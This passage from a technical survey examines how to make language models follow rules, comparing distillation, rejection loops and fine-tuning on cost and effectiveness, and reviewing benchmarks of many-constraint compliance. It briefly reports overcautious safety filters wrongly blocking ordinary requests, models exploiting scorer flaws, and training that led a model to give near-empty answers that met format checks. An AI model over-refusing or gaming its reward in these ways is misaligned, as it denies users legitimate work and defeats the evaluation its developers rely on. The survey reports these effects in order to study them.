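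The new score is −4.6 for an answer at the 1st percentile, −0.7 at the median and −0.01 at the 99th percentile. Training therefore discourages bad answers more than it rewards the very best ones. The scale of the original scores does not affect the new score. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make flaws in the scorer harder to exploit.

BOND minimizes a weighted sum of the forward and reverse divergences from the best-of-n distribution. In the first experiments, a T5 model summarized news articles, and u was estimated from 16 extra samples per prompt. With n = 8, weighting the two divergences equally reduced both. It also raised the ranks of the answers about as much as training on the reverse divergence alone, while training on the forward divergence alone raised them less.

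The share of the best-of-n gain that survives is hard to express as a percentage. Sessa and colleagues plot divergences and average ranks during training. The average of log u is −1 for the base model and would be −1/n for a perfect copy of best-of-n, or −0.125 at n = 8. The closest figure for answer quality comes from the experiment by Liu, Qian and Chen described earlier, where training on an eight-answer search made a single answer as good as the best of two to four.

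A model trained to copy best-of-n can't outperform best-of-n, and in the summary experiments the scores leveled off sooner for smaller n. Sessa and colleagues therefore repeat the process, using the trained model to generate the answers for the next round. If each round copied best-of-2 perfectly, ten rounds would give best-of-1,024 without drawing 1,024 answers to a prompt. But as with best-of-n, a high enough effective n favors answers that the scorer overrates, so the developer has to decide when to stop.

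The practical version, J-BOND, compares one answer from the model in training with two from a slowly updated copy. An answer that scores below both gets a penalty of log 16, and any other answer gets none. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, the same penalty that log u gives.

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND on Gemma 7B with REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning, run at four strengths of the KL penalty. J-BOND achieved a better trade-off between score and distance from the original model than any of the four REINFORCE runs, and it did not require choosing a penalty strength in advance. The scores came from the same kind of learned scorer that guided the training, so they do not measure whether people would prefer the answers. Google used J-BOND to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

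*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) argues that repeated distillation takes too much computation because each round needs several new samples per prompt. The paper proves that repeated distillation converges to the equilibrium of a game in which two models compete to give the higher-scoring answer. Without a pull toward the base model, this equilibrium favors only the top-scoring answers. With a pass-or-fail score, all passing answers tie for the top, and repeated distillation with perfect copying and random tie-breaking would approach g.

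Yang and colleagues' alternative trains directly on the chance of beating the current model. In their experiments, it performed at least as well as J-BOND and used less computation for sampling and training.

### Training away the prompt

An operator whose instructions already work well may want to stop paying to include them in every request. In prompt distillation, the developer runs the model with the instructions in place, records its answers to a range of requests, and then trains the same model to give these answers without the instructions. Training minimizes the forward divergence from the prompted model to the unprompted one. Each answer is more informative if the developer records the prompted model's full next-token probabilities rather than the sampled text alone.

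This method uses every sample without testing it, so it is convenient when few outputs would pass a test or the rule is hard to turn into a classifier. The requests need to include cases where the instructions should make no difference. If the bank's training data contained only requests about investments, the chatbot might also learn to deflect ordinary questions about account fees.

A perfect copy of the prompted model would reproduce its violations and its narrower range of answers. A copy of Kim and colleagues' prompted Gemma-2B, for example, would write "amazing" too early in the text, as the original did. Filtering the recorded answers would remove the violations but leave the range narrow. To restore the variety, the developer would need to weight the answers as DPG does, which is in effect what Kim and colleagues' warm start does.

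### Training for a procedure that stays in place

If an operator plans to keep a rejection loop or best-of-n, the developer can train the model to perform well with that procedure instead of on its first attempt. If each attempt has probability p of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is already 0.5, raising it further barely helps a system that makes 64 attempts.

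Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, derive how much each training example should count under such a system. They multiply the ordinary fine-tuning update by

w = N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / [1 − (1 − p)^N]

which is close to 1 when success is very rare and falls toward 0 as success within N attempts becomes certain:

| Chance of success per attempt | Weight for N = 4 | Weight for N = 64 |
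|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.008 |
| 50% | 0.27 | nearly 0 |

This helps correct the imbalance in filtered fine-tuning, where a fixed number of draws per prompt gives easy prompts the most weight. It also suits a rejection loop, where the hardest prompts account for most of the draws. It adds negligible computation to training, because the developer already computes p for each training answer.

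Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems with at least one correct answer.

| Training objective | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.8 | 29.6 | 46.3 | 59.8 |
| Success within 4 attempts | 15.2 | 30.5 | 49.2 | 63.8 |
| Success within 16 attempts | 14.5 | 30.1 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
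| Success within 64 attempts | 13.5 | 28.5 | 49.4 | 67.6 |

The standard errors are about two percentage points, so the loss of 2.3 points on a single attempt could be noise, but the gain of 7.8 points at 64 attempts is well above that. In a reinforcement learning version, success within 32 attempts rose from 35.8% to 40.0%. Training for majority voting, where the system returns the most common answer, gained only one to two points. Ousherovitch and Tewari warn that the weights can make the updates much noisier, which can reduce performance.

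The results assume that something can identify the correct answer among the 64. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) measured performance with and without that assumption. After Gemma 2B was trained for best-of-n, the share of MATH problems with a correct answer among 32 attempts rose from 60% to 67%. But when a scoring model chose the answer, accuracy rose only from 26.8% to 30.8%. The scorer selected a wrong answer on more than half of the problems for which the trained model had produced a correct one. A better scorer could therefore have raised accuracy far more than the training did.

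Training for a run-time procedure can also prepare one model for users with conflicting preferences. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which answers are numbers y from 0 to 1. One criterion scores an answer as 1 − y² and the other as 1 − (1 − y)². Ordinary training on the average score produces a model that always answers 0.5, which scores 0.75 on both criteria. If the system will draw two answers and choose the one that scores higher on whichever criterion applies, the ideal model spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1. The chosen answers then score 0.83 on average.

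A single answer from that model would average only 0.67. A model trained for a loop can therefore perform worse without the loop than an ordinarily trained model would. An operator who controls the whole service can accept this, but a developer who intends to publish the weights cannot count on users to keep the loop.

### Comparisons on the same task

Kim and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by applying rejection, prompting, filtered fine-tuning and DPG to the same two constraints, but they did not test guidance during generation. OpenAI's JSON results do not show how useful the outputs would have been with masking alone. No published study appears to compare guidance, rejection and training on one constraint with equal computation.

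Dai and Du cite Karan and Du, who compared reinforcement learning for reasoning with a run-time method that leaves the weights unchanged. The run-time method samples whole answers in proportion to the base model's probability raised to a power greater than one, which favors answers to which the model already assigns a high probability. It repeatedly regenerates an answer from a random point onward and uses the model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. On problems like those used in the reinforcement learning, a single answer from the run-time method was about as accurate as one from a model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Over several answers, the run-time method was more accurate because its answers were more varied.

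This fits a smaller check by Kruszewski and colleagues. They had each of their trained models write 16 proofs of one problem and found that the original model already gave those proofs high probability. In both cases, reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made answers the model could already give more likely, as amortization should. Neither experiment tested a rule that the base model almost never follows, where a run-time method would have far fewer compliant answers to draw on.

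A customer who cannot obtain a model's weights can still use a more limited form of training. Dai and Du describe BBox-Adapter, which trains a small language model to score the text of a larger one that the customer can reach only through a provider's interface. The small model learns from good answers for the customer's task and ordinary answers from the large model. At run time, the large model proposes several next sentences, and the small one determines which to continue from. The customer trains only the small model but pays for the extra proposals on every request.

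## Working out when training pays for itself

Whether training costs less overall than a rejection loop depends on how many outputs the operator delivers before the rule or the model changes.

### The break-even volume

Let c be the cost of generating one answer and v the cost of checking it. If a share a of the answers pass, the loop draws 1/a answers per delivered output and spends (c + v)/a on them. Training costs T and raises the acceptance rate to a′. With the check still in place, N outputs cost N(c + v)/a without training and T + N(c + v)/a′ with it. The two totals are equal at

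N = T / [(c + v)(1/a − 1/a′)]

and training is cheaper beyond that volume. Where acceptance varies between prompts, 1/a and 1/a′ stand for the average number of draws per request.

Training with DPG, like the loop, consists largely of drawing and checking samples, so counting T in samples is convenient and makes the factor c + v cancel. The first two cases below are the experiments with GUARD, which trains a model and keeps the loop. The third is hypothetical and uses the same training budget as the first.

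| Rule | Draws per output before training | Draws per output after | Training samples | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text contains "amazing" | 435 | 2.4 | 800,000 | 1,850 outputs |
| The story ends happily | 200 | 3.3 | 1,500,000 | 7,600 outputs |
| A rule obeyed 99% of the time, raised to 99.9% | 1.010 | 1.001 | 800,000 | 88 million outputs |

On cost alone, then, a rule that the base model rarely follows belongs in the weights.

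The first two volumes depend on comparing training with a loop around an unprompted model. If a prompt alone had raised acceptance of the "amazing" rule to 20%, the loop would have needed 5 draws instead of 435, and training would have paid for itself only after about 308,000 outputs. So *a* should be the acceptance rate under the best prompt the operator is willing to use.

The formula also shows when to stop training. Suppose another 800,000 samples doubled the acceptance rate in the first case, from 41.6% to 83.2%. That would save only 1.2 more draws per output, so it would take about 670,000 outputs to make up for the extra samples.

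### Rules the model already follows

If the base model's acceptance rate is a, training can save at most 1/a − 1 draws per output. For a rule obeyed 99% of the time, that is about 0.01, so even a perfect model would have to produce 79 million outputs to save as many draws as the 800,000 samples used to train it. A developer might need only 10,000 samples, of which about 100 would be violations. If training on them raised the rate to 99.9%, it would save 10,000 draws after 1.1 million outputs. Kim and colleagues recommend not training when the base model's acceptance rate is high enough, because an operator can simply run the loop on that model.

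Training breaks even much sooner if the operator drops the check afterward. Suppose a check uses a quarter as much compute as a generation. The loop around the untrained model uses the equivalent of 1.26 generations per output. Keeping the check after training saves about 0.01 of a generation per output, while dropping it saves 0.26. The 800,000 checked training samples use as much compute as a million generations, so training breaks even after 3.8 million outputs without the check, compared with 88 million with it. About 3,800 of those 3.8 million unchecked outputs would be violations.

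However, the operator could drop the check without training anything and save just as much compute. The benefit of training in that case is a lower violation rate. Over 10 million outputs, it prevents 90,000 of the 100,000 violations that the unchecked base model would deliver, using about 11 generations' worth of compute for each. The loop would prevent all the violations that its test can detect, using about 26 generations for each. Moving from the trained model without a check to the loop would therefore take an extra 1.6 million generations to prevent the last 10,000 violations, or about 160 each. That is probably too much compute to use to avoid a malformed JSON file that the receiving program can reject and request again, but very little to use to avoid giving help with a weapon.

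For the "amazing" rule, dropping the check isn't a real option, because 58% of the trained model's outputs still break the rule.

### Costs that a count of samples omits

Training has to compute gradients, which are used to adjust the model's weights, as well as draw samples. GUARD's algorithm gives a sample that fails the test a weight of zero, so it needs no gradient. If the acceptance rate rose steadily to 41.6% in the first experiment, fewer than 333,000 of the 800,000 samples needed gradients. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, the price list of a company that rents out training on open-weight models, gives a rough idea of the cost. At standard context lengths, training on a token costs 0.7 to 1.8 times as much as generating one. At 1.8 times, gradients would raise the first break-even volume from 1,850 to at most about 3,200 outputs.

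Evaluation can use more samples than training. To measure how close their models were to g, Kim and colleagues drew about a million samples from the base model in each experiment. Adding these to the training samples raises the break-even volumes to about 4,300 and 13,000 outputs. An operator who only wants to know the new acceptance rate needs just 1,000 draws, which would measure a rate of 41.6% to within about 1.6 percentage points. But 1,000 draws from a model that obeys a rule 99.9% of the time would contain only one violation on average, so confirming an improvement from 99% to 99.9% with any precision takes tens of thousands of draws.

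The formula leaves out delay, which is another reason to train when the model rarely follows the rule. If drawing and checking a text took one second, a user would wait over seven minutes on average for one containing "amazing" before training and 2.4 seconds after it. If the model already follows a rule 99% of the time, only one request in a hundred needs a second draw, so training barely changes the wait.

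Discounts for work that can wait also favor training. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a service, generally available since November 2026, that halves the price of model calls if the customer accepts a 24-hour completion target. A developer can generate training samples this way, but users of a live chatbot can't wait a day for answers. Getting the discount only on training samples would halve the break-even volume. If users can also wait until the next day, the operator can generate and check their outputs at the same discount, so training no longer has this advantage.

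Caching strengthens the financial case for the loop over training, because resampling an answer reuses the same prompt and providers charge much less to read a prompt they have recently stored. *Flagship models*, an OpenAI price list, puts GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million input tokens, $0.10 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. With a prompt of 5,000 tokens and a reply of 200, a first draw costs about 1.2 cents and a repeat 0.25 cents. Training eliminates only repeats, so each draw it avoids saves about a fifth of what the formula assumes. Caching also lowers the cost of a check that begins with the same long instructions every time. For common questions, the operator can also store an answer that has passed and reuse it without generating or checking a new one.

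### Prices in late 2026

Some providers charge more to run a fine-tuned model than the original. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, from OpenAI's price list, OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 mini* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

| Model | Training | Original model, input / output | Fine-tuned model, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5 | 0.40 / 1.60 | 0.80 / 3.20 |
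| Gemini 3.8 Flash, global servers, from January 2027 | 10 | 1.50 / 7.50 | 1.50 / 7.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, regional servers | 10 | 1.65 / 9.90 | 2.48 / 14.85 |

If c′ is the cost of generating an answer with the trained model, the saving per output becomes (c + v)/a − (c′ + v)/a′, which can be negative. When generation costs twice as much after training and a check costs a quarter of an original generation, training saves money only if it multiplies the acceptance rate by more than 1.8. An operator using GPT-4.1 mini could therefore never recover the cost of training for a rule that the model already follows at least 56% of the time, even if training made it perfect. For Gemini 3.5 Flash on regional servers, the threshold is 71%.

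Switching to a newer model can be better value than training an older one. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends as the replacement for GPT-4.1 mini, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. An operator could generate at least six replies from GPT-6 Luna for the price of one reply of the same length from a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, and keep one that passes.

Suppose the bank runs its chatbot on Gemini 3.8 Flash with prompts of 500 tokens and replies of 300, and that 80% of replies pass its test for investment advice. At the January prices, each reply costs 0.3 cents and checking it costs a quarter as much, for a total of 0.375 cents. Collecting 10,000 passing replies takes 12,500 draws and costs $47. Google charges for every training token on each pass, so three passes over the 8 million tokens cost $240. If training raised the acceptance rate to 99%, the bank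 would save 0.24 draws, or 0.09 cents, per passing reply and recover the $287 it spent on data and training after about 319,000 such replies.

That sum excludes wages. If preparing the data and testing the result took $5,000 of staff time, the break-even volume would be 5.9 million replies. For a model of this price, the engineers probably cost far more than the computation.

Training can also save money by removing instructions from the prompt. If the bank's instructions took up 5,000 tokens, omitting them would save 0.75 cents per request at the ordinary input price, and $280 of training would pay for itself after about 37,000 requests. At the cached price, which is a tenth of the ordinary price, it would take about 370,000 requests.

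### Who can still fine-tune, and for how long

Customers who don't hold a model's weights can fine-tune it only if its provider offers that service, and OpenAI is withdrawing its own. In May 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it. In July, it excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

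Models that customers have already fine-tuned work only as long as their base models are available. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027, along with every fine-tuned version of them. It announced this three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months. A customer who finished training GPT-4.1 on December 5, 2026 would have 40 days to recover the cost. That would take 46 outputs a day in the "amazing" case and 2.2 million a day for the rule obeyed 99% of the time.

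Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until March 31, 2027. In May 2026, it began offering reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, but only to approved customers.

Google is extending its tuning service, and made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, 2026. It also sells reinforcement learning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Its price list for tuning includes no Gemini 4 model, so customers who want to train the weights must use an older generation.

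In February 2026, Amazon's cloud service Bedrock added reinforcement fine-tuning for open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and the Qwen family (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). AWS also lets customers fine-tune other models, including several from Amazon's Nova family and Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024.

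When a supplier retires an open-weight model, customers have to move, but they can still train and run it elsewhere because the weights are public. Thinking Machines retired 19 such models from its service on June 12, 2026 alone.

T is therefore a recurring cost, which a developer pays again whenever the rule changes or a new base model replaces the old one. Fine-tuning for the new model may also not be available in time. A customer running a production service on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked on Google's developer forum roughly when Google would support supervised fine-tuning for a Gemini 3 model (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). Google did not yet offer it for any Gemini 3 model and had scheduled the shutdown of Gemini 2.5 Pro for June 17, 2026.

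If a trained model stays in use for M months, the operator must deliver at least N/M outputs a month to break even. GPT-4.1 will shut down after 21 months, so the bank would need about 15,000 replies a month over that period to recover its $287. If it rewrote its rule every quarter, it would need 106,000 a month, or almost 2 million with staff time included. Before each round of training, it should measure the acceptance rate again, because a new base model may follow the rule more often, in which case training would save less.

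## Stacking many constraints

Most services enforce several rules at once. The bank's chatbot may have to avoid investment advice, answer in the customer's language, keep replies under 100 words and never name a competitor. An answer is acceptable only if it follows every rule, so the operator's costs depend on the joint acceptance rate, the share of answers that follow them all.

### How joint acceptance falls

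When rules are independent, the probability that an answer follows all of them is the product of the probabilities that it follows each one. If a model follows each of ten rules 90% of the time, 35% of its answers follow all ten, and a rejection loop needs 2.9 draws on average. If it follows each rule half the time, the loop needs an average of 1,024 draws. Training the model to follow each rule 99% of the time would reduce the average to 1.1.

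Each independent rule adds its own −log Z to the distance between the base model and g. The number of draws grows exponentially with this distance, by a factor of about 2.7 per nat. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* gives this relation for single tokens, and it also holds for whole answers.

If the rules are correlated, the separate compliance rates only bound the joint rate. The joint rate is at most the lowest separate rate and at least one minus the sum of the violation rates. It equals that minimum when no answer breaks more than one rule.

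| Rules | Acceptance rate of each | Lowest joint rate | Joint rate if independent | Highest joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 0% | 37% | 99% |

If a model follows each of ten rules 90% of the time, it could follow all ten at once anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time, depending on how its failures are correlated, so the developer has to measure that joint rate directly. The correlation hardly matters when the model follows each rule 99% of the time.

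*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve rules. The rules were of 36 types that a program can check, such as an exact number of sentences or a forbidden letter. With eight rules in the prompt, the models obeyed each one 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. The share of fully compliant answers fell below half at seven rules for the best model, GPT-5.5, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15.

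Vasileva measured whether violations of different rules tend to occur together, using φ, a correlation coefficient for two pass-or-fail results. It averaged 0.067 over about 600 pairs of rules, which is close to independence. The exceptions were rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, φ was 0.50 between a rule that sets the number of sentences and a rule that their first letters must spell a word, because an answer with the wrong number of sentences usually fails both. If a model obeys each of two rules 90% of the time, it obeys both 81% of the time when violations are independent and 85.5% of the time when φ is 0.5.

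These figures are medians across models, and some models behave very differently. Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed individual rules about equally often, 46% and 42% of the time. But Llama's answers obeyed every rule only 12% of the time, compared with 39% for Gemini, whose answers tended to obey all the rules or none. A refusal or an answer cut off by a length limit can break many rules at once. In an earlier version of the study, Vasileva also tested models that select objects from pictures, and φ was 0.89, because a model that misreads a picture gets most of the rules wrong at once.

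Rules in a prompt also make each other harder to follow. In Vasileva's data, the average acceptance rate was 72% for a single rule, and the average rate per rule was multiplied by 0.922 with each rule added. Rates measured one rule at a time therefore overstate the rate for all the rules together. This effect does not apply to a rule that the operator checks afterward without mentioning it to the model.

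Across three models, allowing five attempts raised the share of prompts with a fully compliant answer by at most 22 to 24 percentage points. The predicted gain was over 50 points if attempts were independent, but a model that fails on a prompt tends to fail on it again. Asking the model to plan first did not help, and asking it to correct its answer added between 0 and 11.5 points.

### Rules that conflict

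If no answer can satisfy all the rules, Z is zero, g does not exist, and a rejection loop never stops. The lower bound implies that two rules can be incompatible only if their acceptance rates on a given prompt sum to 100% or less, but ten rules can be impossible to satisfy together even if the model obeys each one 90% of the time.

Conflicts become common as rules accumulate. When Vasileva combined rules at random, a compatibility checker rejected about 32% of sets of four and 98% of sets of twelve. An operator who lets customers choose their own rules needs a similar check.

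Without a priority order for conflicting rules, the model determines which one is broken. Vasileva wrote 444 prompts with provably incompatible rules. When one rule banned a letter and another required a word containing it, the models included the word 73% of the time and never obeyed the ban. However, when one rule banned digits and another required numbers with a given sum, the models usually obeyed the ban.

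Developers can train models to rank instructions by their source, for example putting the operator's standing instructions above the user's requests. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests this with conflicting instructions, and Claude Opus 4.7 followed the ranking 97.2% of the time. It failed in about one of every 36 conflicts, which is too often for a rule whose violations are dangerous.

Graded scores avoid the impossible case because their sum still ranks the answers when none does well on all of them. An operator can use pass-or-fail tests for the rules that must hold and graded scores for the rest, with weights that determine which rule takes priority in a conflict.

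### Wrongful blocking

False refusals accumulate in the same way as violations. If each of twenty independent filters wrongly blocks 0.5% of acceptable outputs, together they block 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%. The total would be 10% if no two filters wrongly blocked the same output, and 0.5% if they all blocked the same ones. Filters for related subjects probably share some mistakes, which lowers the total but concentrates the refusals on the same users, such as biologists.

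To keep the total false-refusal rate below 1%, the operator would have to hold each of the twenty filters to about 0.05%. Lowering a filter's rate that far also makes it miss more violations. With a single classifier for all the rules, the operator has only one false-refusal rate to control, but has to retrain and retest the classifier whenever a rule changes.

The damage from false rejections depends on where the filters act. If output filters wrongly reject 9.5% of answers at random, resampling takes only about 1.1 draws per request on average. But if the filters react to the subject of the conversation, they will reject the next answer too. An input filter blocks the request before the model answers, so there is nothing to resample.

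Even a single filter can make more errors when a prompt contains more material that could trigger it. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, asked models to write business reports containing long lists of ordinary words (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, 2026). The longer the list, the more often Claude Opus 4.7's safety classifier blocked the request, apparently because some combinations of words looked dangerous. Arize removed suspicious words from the vocabulary but still had to retry many requests.

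### Composing rules at run time

The target distribution for several tests multiplies them all into the base model's probability:

g(y) = a(y) b₁(y) b₂(y) … bₙ(y) / Z

Dai and Du describe stacking constraints as adding energies. An energy is a number that is lower for better outputs, and an output's probability is proportional to exp(−energy), so adding energies multiplies probabilities. The operator can add or remove a rule by changing one term in the sum, and can enforce combinations of rules that nobody trained for.

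Suppose replies vary in five respects, such as language and tone, and each has four options. A single model trained on complete specifications would need training examples covering enough of the 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Composition, which combines separately trained components, needs only 20 of them, one for each option. Dai and Du report that image models trained separately on single facial attributes can be combined to generate faces with sets of attributes that never occurred together in the training data.

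The product is exact when the text alone determines whether each condition holds, as with a pass-or-fail test. When a component is a classifier's probability, the conditions must also be independent given the text. Suppose one classifier gives a reply a 50% chance of being free of investment advice, and another gives it a 50% chance of being free of sales talk. The product is 25%, but if the uncertainty in both cases comes from the same ambiguous phrase, the true chance that the reply is free of both may be 50%.

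Multiplying the probabilities of separately fine-tuned models causes another error, because it counts the base model's preferences once for each model. In the bank chatbot example, g gives the two permitted replies probabilities in the ratio 5 to 3. If two fine-tuned models both preserve this ratio, multiplying their probabilities changes it to 25 to 9, which raises the first reply's share from 62.5% to 74%. The correct formula divides each fine-tuned model's probability by the base model's, multiplies the resulting ratios together, and then multiplies by the base model's probability once.

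Dai and Du also point out that energies from separate training runs have no common scale, so the operator has to choose their weights. They add that each component has to be accurate on the outputs that the combination makes likely, and those outputs may be rare in the component's training data. For example, a classifier trained on English replies may fail when a language rule makes the chatbot answer in Polish.

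Other logical operations need more care. Allowing outputs that satisfy either of two models requires mixing their distributions in proportions that depend on the constant that makes each model's probabilities sum to one. In Dai and Du's example, ignoring these constants gives the broader of two distributions 72% of the mixture instead of half. Subtracting a model's energy to avoid the outputs it would produce may not yield a valid distribution, because the resulting unnormalized probabilities can sum to infinity.

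### Why combined sampling is harder

Outputs that satisfy every component may form a small region that each component alone rarely reaches. Dai and Du recommend approaching this region gradually, through a series of softer versions of the combined target. But these intermediate versions can't be obtained simply by combining the intermediate versions of each component.

Multiplying the value functions for separate rules can give a text sampler the wrong joint value. For two rules, the joint value of a partial answer is the share of its continuations that pass both. Suppose half of the continuations keep the reply under 20 words and half explain all the bank's fees, but none do both. Each rule's value is 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but the true joint value is zero. If the same half passed both tests, the true joint value would be 0.5.

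The error disappears once the text is complete, because each test then returns 0 or 1. So sequential Monte Carlo with multiplied guides can still converge to g, but it may need many more parallel texts.

Masking has a related problem. Each rule may permit some next tokens while no token satisfies them all, so the software has to go back and change earlier tokens or discard the text. This becomes more likely as rules are added, even when there are complete answers that obey all of them.

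### Composing rules in the weights

In training, a developer can combine rules by maximizing a weighted sum of their scores minus the KL penalty. The ideal result is proportional to

a(y) exp([w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y)]/λ)

which is the same distribution that adding the weighted energies at run time would give. After training, however, the weights w are fixed, and changing the balance between rules means training again.

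Small differences in the rules' weights can have large effects. Suppose one answer satisfies only the first rule, which has a weight of 1, and another satisfies only the second, which has a weight of 0.8. If λ is 0.1, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's is e² ≈ 7.4 times what it was under the base model.

Partial credit can also leave a model worse at obeying all the rules at once than all-or-nothing credit would. Suppose the base model obeys each of ten independent rules half the time, and λ is 0.1. If the score is the share of rules obeyed, a perfectly trained model would obey each rule only 73% of the time, and all ten 4.4% of the time. If the score is instead 1 for obeying all ten rules and 0 otherwise, it would obey all ten 96% of the time.

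But the all-or-nothing score is hard to learn from. If only one answer in 1,024 passes at the start, more than 99% of GRPO's groups of eight would contain no passing answer. Strict scoring can work when the model already passes fairly often, so a developer could begin with partial credit and switch to the strict score once passing answers became common. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment in which training Llama 4 Maverick to satisfy complete lists of criteria raised the share of dialogues it passed by 6.7 percentage points.

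Training objectives interfere because they change the same weights. A small step along one objective's gradient, the direction in which its score rises fastest, changes another objective's score in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. If the dot product is negative, that step lowers the second score. Training on both together helps only when the combined update still raises both scores.

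Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) show in *LIFT* how training on narrow rules can damage other behavior. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, on two datasets. IFTrain rewards the model only for following rules about wording and format that a program can check. LIFT-Train consists of tasks to write documents on set topics, and most of its reward depends on the content and format of each section.

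| Test | Original model | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (wording and format) | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench (documents with content rules) | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF (expert-written criteria) | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench (complex instructions) | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each dataset mainly improved the test that resembled it. Training on IFTrain also cut the median length of the model's answers to validation prompts from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390, and some answers contained little more than the required words. Rewarding the content of answers prevented this, including in a version of LIFT-Train that used prompts like IFTrain's. LIFT-Train's large gain on LIFT-Bench comes partly from using the same scoring method in training and testing, and its other gains are too small to mean much.

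Training on a mixture of rule types worked better than training on one type. Goldstein and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on rules for single sections, rules for the whole document, or a mixture of the same size. Training only on section rules raised the score for whole-document rules from 60.4 to 80.5, but the mixture raised it to 89.6. Training only on whole-document rules raised the score for section rules from 69.1 to 79.8, compared with 91.9 for the mixture. Presenting easy tasks before hard ones made no difference. These rules were mostly compatible, so the experiment shows little about rules that conflict.

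### Merging separately trained models

A developer can also train a separate copy of the model for each rule and merge the copies, usually by averaging their weights. Merging takes no further training, but averaging weakens each change. Suppose the base model gives investment advice in 20% of its replies. One copy has learned to do so in only 1%, while a copy trained on an unrelated rule still does so in 20%. If the log-odds of giving advice change linearly with the weights, averaging the two copies produces a model that gives advice in 4.8% of its replies.

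Adding the full weight changes from both copies to the base model would keep the rate at 1% under the same assumption. For small changes, this approximates multiplying the two copies' token probabilities and dividing by the base model's. Larger changes interact in ways this approximation misses. The merged model may then obey neither rule reliably, so the developer has to test it as a new model.

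Combining the outputs of the separate models avoids these interactions. Choosing one of the two copies at random for each request would enforce each rule only half the time and give advice in 10.5% of replies. Multiplying the two copies' probabilities and dividing by the base model's probabilities enforces both rules, but requires running all three models for every token.

### How many instructions current models obey

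In 2025, the best models had difficulty including a few hundred required words in a report. In IFScale, the test introduced by *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, 20 models wrote a business report that had to contain up to 500 specified words. With 500 required words, the best model included 68% of them. According to Kutomanov, the errors at high counts were mostly omissions. With 150 to 200 required words, models were noticeably more likely to omit those near the end of the list, while at higher counts the omissions were spread more evenly.

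When Arize repeated the test in May 2026, newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the lists until the models began to fail. DeepSeek V4 Pro started omitting words at about 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000. At 5,000 words, Claude Opus 4.7 included about half, and GPT-5.5 included 99%, omitting about 50.

The kinds of failure also changed. At very high counts, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that it could not complete the report. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well up to about 5,000 words, but beyond that it could use up its output limit on reasoning and return little or no report.

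Models can easily include a required word, but they do much worse when the rules vary. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for short essays that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always the same: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. The table shows the percentage of essays that obeyed every rule.

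| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

With 120 or more rules, no essay obeyed them all. If the rules were independent, Sonnet 5's result at 40 rules would mean it obeyed each one about 96.5% of the time. A model can therefore follow nearly every rule and still rarely produce a fully compliant answer. How the rule list was formatted had no consistent effect. Moving the list from the standing instructions to the user's message helped some models and hurt others.

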